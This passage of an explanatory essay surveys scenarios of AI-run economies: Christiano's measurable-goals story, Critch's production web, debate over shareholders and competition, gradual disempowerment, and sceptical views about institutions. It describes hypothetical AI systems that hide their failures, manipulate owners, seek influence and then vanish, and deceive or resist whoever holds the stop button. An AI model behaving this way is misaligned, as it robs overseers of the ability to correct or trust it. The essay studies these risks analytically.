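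The argument from exhaustion is also weakest for the highest-stakes decisions. Reviewers are exhausted because there are too many transcripts, but a company that makes thirty major training and release decisions a year could have several rested people spend a week on each. Models could handle most of the flags to free up time for this, and each decision could have different reviewers and at least one adviser whose evidence doesn't come from the agents.

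## Scenarios of an economy run by automated firms

In every case so far, people outside the automated chain could still step in. A court ended Robodebt, and the stock exchanges cancelled the absurd trades of May 2010. Some AI researchers have described futures in which automated firms run so much of the economy that hardly anyone is left outside the chain. These stories are unsupported by measurements, and the two best known date from 2019 and 2021, before AI agents could do much useful work. But they extend the furniture firm's problem to a whole society, and critics have closely questioned how each step would happen.

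### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano assumes that developers have not solved intent alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its users want. The first of the essay's two stories is a chain of four claims.

The scenario starts with the claim that measurable goals are easier to train for. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. But it can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would make the country better, because the answer takes years to appear and people disagree about how to judge it. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

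Institutions then adopt systems that pursue measurable goals. A company measures profit, a police force measures complaints and reported crime, and a legislature measures whether voters feel it is solving their problems.

Over time, the measures reflect what people want less and less. The police systems learn to reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed the world when it hasn't.

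Finally, people become less able to correct the problems. At first they notice them, improve the measures and ban the worst tricks. As the economy grows more complicated, this work becomes too hard for unaided people, so they hand it to AI systems that themselves pursue measurable goals. Voters and managers judge how things are going by the same figures that the systems have learned to raise. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals and looks worse on those figures. Christiano expects no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really do get richer for a time.

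The drift has happened without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives the example of CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and officers' activity, which affects promotions and pay. Citing a podcast, Clarke writes that New York once reported an 80 per cent fall in crime when officers privately put it at about 40 per cent. The false figure was believable because crime had fallen, and the exaggeration came out because people could ask the officers. The pressure on academics to publish is a milder case. It distorts research, but universities still do important work, so people can live with a flawed measure for decades. Christiano's story therefore depends mostly on the last claim, because if people can still find out what is happening and act on it, the result is a scandal followed by reform.

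### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario that begins with management software that reads a company's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without their involvement, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other, at first in materials, property, construction and utilities. Critch calls this group of companies the "production web". Once they have robot factories that can make almost anything, they no longer need outside suppliers. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years nearly all the human staff have left, with generous retirement packages.

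The companies roughly aim to maximise production in their industries, but nobody wrote that aim down. It is encoded in parameters that training tuned to whatever worked in the software's early days. People are pleased at first, because goods are very cheap. Regulators lose the paper trail when the companies stop using human-run banks, and they have no case under competition law, which deals mainly with harm to consumers. Board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans die out.

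Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks survive by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom until the stricter countries give in. These versions all illustrate what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches its result whoever carries out the steps. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

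Competition also keeps the companies automated. If a manager at the furniture firm has to approve every timber contract, which takes a day, a rival whose software answers the supplier within a minute gets the wood. If a regulator closes the rival, or its owners bring back a manager, the supplier sells to the next-fastest buyer. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, explains that roles and market structure account for such an outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

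If this is right, making one company's software safer achieves little. A rule that applies to every firm could achieve much more. For example, if every timber contract had to wait a day, a faster rival would gain no advantage.

*TASRA* (2023), a later classification of AI risks by Critch and Stuart Russell, has a separate category for harm from AI with so many creators that no one is uniquely accountable. Accountability may already be similarly unclear for the risks that companies acknowledge. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the AI risks acknowledged by the world's largest companies with experts' ratings of who should deal with each risk, and found no apparent relationship. This is weak evidence, since a company can acknowledge a risk and do nothing about it, or work on one without mentioning it.

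### The argument over shareholders

In the discussion below Critch's post, Christiano objected that competition doesn't fully explain the story's outcome. A firm whose software faithfully served its shareholders would also automate everything, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as possible. It would then give the shareholders the proceeds. Competition can force firms to produce and invest, but it doesn't determine who benefits in the end. If drinking water ran short, faithful software would work as hard to secure water for the owners as to secure electricity for the factories. A faithful automated chief executive that saw disaster coming would explain it to the board.

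Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first the board meets the automated chief executive regularly and corrects its course. Then the board notices that the meetings make the company slower than its rivals, and tells the software to act without meeting first. The software may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop, but they can't reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes agreement harder. In the terms used for the earlier cases, each board removes a human checkpoint to save time, knowing what it is giving up.

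Christiano considers software that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want a textbook example of misalignment, so his dispute with Critch is partly about what that word means. Both describe company boards that end up with something they didn't want, but Christiano blames the software, while Critch blames the race that made the boards stop checking it.

The rest is about quantities. Christiano argued that looking after people costs too little to put a firm out of the running. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99 per cent of their returns, while one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If everyone earns the same return, that owner's wealth grows at 95/99, or 96 per cent, of the average rate. Let *g* be this ratio and *G* the factor by which the whole economy has grown. The owner then keeps this fraction of the original share:

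fraction kept = G^(g − 1)

For an economy that has grown 10,000-fold, the formula gives 69 per cent. Christiano's own rough estimate was about half. The same formula shows what happens if human checks make a firm grow more slowly:

| What the owner does differently | Growth relative to average | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvests 95% instead of 99% | 0.96 | 69% |
| Reinvests 90% instead of 99% | 0.91 | 43% |
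| Keeps checks that slow growth by a fifth | 0.80 | 16% |
| Keeps checks that slow growth by half | 0.50 | 1% |

Spending a little on people is cheap, as Christiano says, but slow oversight could be very expensive, even more so in a market where the fastest bidder takes the whole contract. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the two men differ over how hard it would be for a board to check its software. The check might take a small team a couple of days or a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

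They also disagreed about coordination. Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano, pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China then produced over $54 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in annual output, and that AI and computing were even more concentrated. He argued that these governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than their own survival. If their AI advisers were honest, the governments would learn of the danger in time, and few enough of them would have to agree for coordination to be feasible. Critch still thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance this century of a race in which two or more cultures give up control of their technology until humanity dies out.

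Christiano also asked for one concrete case of American and Chinese firms cooperating better than the two countries do, since a firm normally loses by freely sharing its methods with foreign competitors. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but didn't work out an example.

To win the argument, Critch would have to identify a decision that a firm faithful to its owners would make as a sensible response to its rivals, but that would leave the owners worse off in a way they couldn't later reverse, and show that governments couldn't impose the same delay on everyone. Christiano would have to show that software can stay faithful after its owners stop checking it, and that its disadvantages are small enough for firms to choose it over a faster but less faithful product.

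Christiano is more convincing about the story as written, because Critch never explains where the shareholders' money goes. But Christiano's objection assumes faithful software, and AI companies can't yet confirm that a model is that trustworthy. Until they can, competition pushes boards to rely on software that isn't faithful, so the two explanations reinforce each other. The AI researcher Rohin Shah judged that the story would be implausible if either problem were much smaller, and Critch agreed.

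### Agents or market forces

A later discussion between Christiano and the researcher Richard Ngo made clear that the systems in Christiano's first story are agents, though they can sound like simple tools because nobody in the story plots anything. It is less clear whether they would also try to protect their own influence.

Christiano's second story is about systems that seek influence. Such a system will score well in training because that is how it gains influence. It would make itself useful for years, and then an automated company might take the money and disappear. During a war or a major cyberattack, many systems might fail together, and people might not be able to recover. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

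Critch avoids treating the production web as an agent. A market does not plan to exclude people, although the software inside some of its firms might. Some readers objected that the worst dangers come from agents with their own goals, and that attention to market forces is a distraction.

The distinction matters for human oversight because owners who accept the loss can switch off a passive system, but one that resists may deceive the person with the stop button. Clarke thinks resistance depends on how general the systems are. Police software that minimises complaints before the end of each day won't run a ten-year campaign against complaining, but it might still protect people better if they don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into better alternatives.

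### How it could become permanent

A bad economy that people can still repair is much less serious than one they are stuck with. Clarke lists five mechanisms that could make the change hard to undo and finds historical parallels for each:

| Mechanism | With automated firms | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Each firm gains by automating, even if all of them lose together | Farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers |
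| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems lobby against limits | Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010 |
| Genuine ambiguity | Every measure looks good, so objections sound vague | Māori in New Zealand at first gained from trade with the British |
| Dependence and lost skills | Nobody remains who can do the work | Farming communities grew too large to return to foraging |
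| Opposition | The systems obstruct or mislead people who try to change them | The British in New Zealand later broke agreements, seized land and fought |

The first three mechanisms mainly cause delay, while dependence and opposition could make the change permanent. New Zealand is the closest parallel because it combines several of these mechanisms. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade for guns, since tribes without them suffered terribly in the wars of the period. But the tribes' combined land sales let more settlers come, and by 1872 the British had much of the power over the country's future.

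Clarke admits that these parallels are far from decisive and suggests looking for cases in which the mechanisms failed. Robodebt is one such case. The department had a savings target, ministers defended the scheme, and the ombudsman's report made its accuracy seem like an open question. The scheme still ended after four years, partly because neither the courts nor the department depended on it to do their work. This suggests that dependence is the most important item in the table. If the furniture firm dismissed its support staff ten years ago and no college trains new ones, nobody can carry out a judge's order to go back to human staff.

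Automated institutions may also be harder for outsiders to understand. Commenting on Clarke's essay, Shah expected AI systems of roughly human ability to replace people one at a time within departments much like today's, so that outsiders could follow a firm's decisions about as well as they do now. Clarke replied that the best way to organise AI systems might be quite different. A firm could give the same model every job from trainee to chief executive, and competition might favour such arrangements even if nobody outside the firm could understand them.

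Slower change could be safer or more dangerous, because a slow failure may attract too little attention, as climate change did for decades, while a very fast one may leave no time to respond. The final state is also uncertain. Clarke's possibilities range from slow extinction to a world better than today's in which people control only a small part of what they could have had.

### Gradual disempowerment

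*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from firms to culture and government. As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, people gradually lose influence as AI systems become better than human experts in many connected areas. No system has to seize power. Firms stop needing human workers and decision-makers, AI produces much of the culture that shapes what people want, and governments run efficiently with little participation by citizens. Each change can speed up the others. For example, a state that gets its taxes from automated firms has less reason to listen to citizens who no longer earn wages.

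In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages would disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners, and if they earn something, people can tax it. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people rather than humans losing it altogether.

A hypothetical example shows why this could be hard for people living in such an economy to judge. A hundred people each earn the same wage, and ten of them own 80 per cent of the capital. Automation then multiplies output by ten and ends all wages.

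| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 0 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 1,000 |
| Income of the ninety | 62 | 200 |
| Their share of all income | 62% | 20% |
| Income of the ten | 38 | 800 |

The ninety are on average three times as rich as before, but their share of income has fallen by two-thirds, and any who own nothing now depend entirely on the state.

Davidson also doubts that powerful people would let themselves lose control. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and with truthful AI advisers they would see the danger and could make a deal to avoid it. Because the process is gradual, society could also study it and respond. Davidson guesses that, if developers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

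Kulveit replied that income collected in people's name doesn't guarantee them a say. Britain's tax office still bears the king's name, but the king no longer decides how the money is spent. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and an institution's AI systems may serve the institution instead of the people who formally run it. One reader found the royal example unconvincing because English and French kings lost their power through wars, revolutions and executions, not gradually and quietly. The objection is right about the history, but power did eventually separate from the title, and a company's board may similarly keep a formal right of approval that gives it little control.

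Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario and found it stronger than expected. In this version, about twenty AI companies and several power blocs compete, and slightly misaligned products sell best because they flatter their users and give them an advantage over other people. Users adopt beliefs that justify relying on these products, and many stop wanting AI that tells them unwelcome truths. Cautious people keep their savings but start fewer companies, so their share shrinks.

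Signs of this might appear in ordinary AI use well before any firm runs itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, argues that workers will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI, and only later with autonomous agents. If these teams outcompete others because they are efficient, but the AI has changed the values behind their work, important work could drift from what people want even though a person still signs it.

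Jedlička criticizes these scenarios for containing only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out strikes, protest movements, hostile voters and other resistance that new technologies have often met. Such resistance makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily make the outcome safe, since Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

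### Institutions as a brake

In the most substantial sceptical case, AI still changes society profoundly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of social change depends more on people and organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

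Critch's production web scenario requires almost all resistance to automation to fail, across an unusual number of institutions at once. Suppose the furniture firm wants a second factory. Management software can cut ten days of planning to a few minutes, but the firm still needs a building permit, a safety inspection, insurance and a loan, which take another ninety days. The software therefore shortens the whole process by only about 10 per cent. For the process to get much faster, the council, the inspector, the insurer and the bank would also have to automate, and each has its own rules, professional habits and fear of being sued. Large firms can also stay inefficient for years without going bankrupt, and customers may refuse to deal with a company with no people in it.

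The other part of the case is the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues see between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading agents. Running a company is largely open-ended. No program can check whether a firm should enter a new market, and the answer may take five years to become clear. If agents stay weak at such decisions, a board that delegates the decisions to them will lose money, and competition will favour firms that kept their managers.

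This is a good reason to doubt that management will disappear within a few years, as it does in Critch's story, but a weaker reason to think it never will. As in AI research, firms have more reason to remove the remaining human steps once the other steps speed up. Agents are also improving at work that people have to judge, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The gap could keep growing even as agents get good enough at open-ended work for many firms to rely on them.

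The gap also supports Christiano's first claim, that AI is better at pursuing what people can measure. A society that automated the checkable parts of every job and neglected the rest would be moving towards the scenario Christiano describes, even if its institutions changed slowly. The sceptics' case therefore depends on institutions continuing to give weight to things that are hard to measure.

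Kapoor and colleagues are open to removing some delays. In their example, clinical trials of new medicines take years, so AI may speed up drug discovery without getting drugs to patients any sooner. They want to find out whether testing can become faster, and they want society to become more resilient to AI's risks. Reformers would have to work out which delays catch errors and which only waste time. Removing the ones that catch errors would help bring about the economy that the sceptics consider unlikely.

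### What would settle it

The accounts predict different things, and some of them are observable long before any production web could exist:

| What to observe | Would support the scenarios | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Firms after a costly automated failure | They restore human checks, then drop them when rivals pull ahead | They restore the checks and keep them |
| Countries with different rules | Firms move, and strict countries relax their rules | Firms accept strict rules to keep their customers there |
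| Official figures and independent surveys | The gap between them widens and nobody closes it | Auditors find the gap and people correct the measure |
| Owners who order a profitable activity to stop | It continues, or they can't tell whether it has stopped | It stops, and an outside inspector confirms this |

Researchers could test Christiano's explanation against Critch's by comparing firms in fierce competition with firms that have no rivals, such as a water company. If boards stop checking their software only where rivals threaten them, competition is the main cause. If software also misleads the water company's board, which has plenty of time to check, the software itself is at fault, and rules against racing would not be enough.

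Some checks have been restored in the cases so far, but these are poor tests of Critch's argument. The trading pauses that followed the 2010 crash applied to all exchanges, and Railway's delay on deletions barely inconveniences customers, so neither check put a firm at a disadvantage. Anthropic made manual approvals optional, but those approvals had caught few dangerous commands. A better test would be a check that catches real errors but loses its firm some business. If the furniture firm brought back the supervisor, lost orders to a faster rival and still employed the supervisor five years later, that would be evidence against Critch's argument, especially if many other firms did the same.
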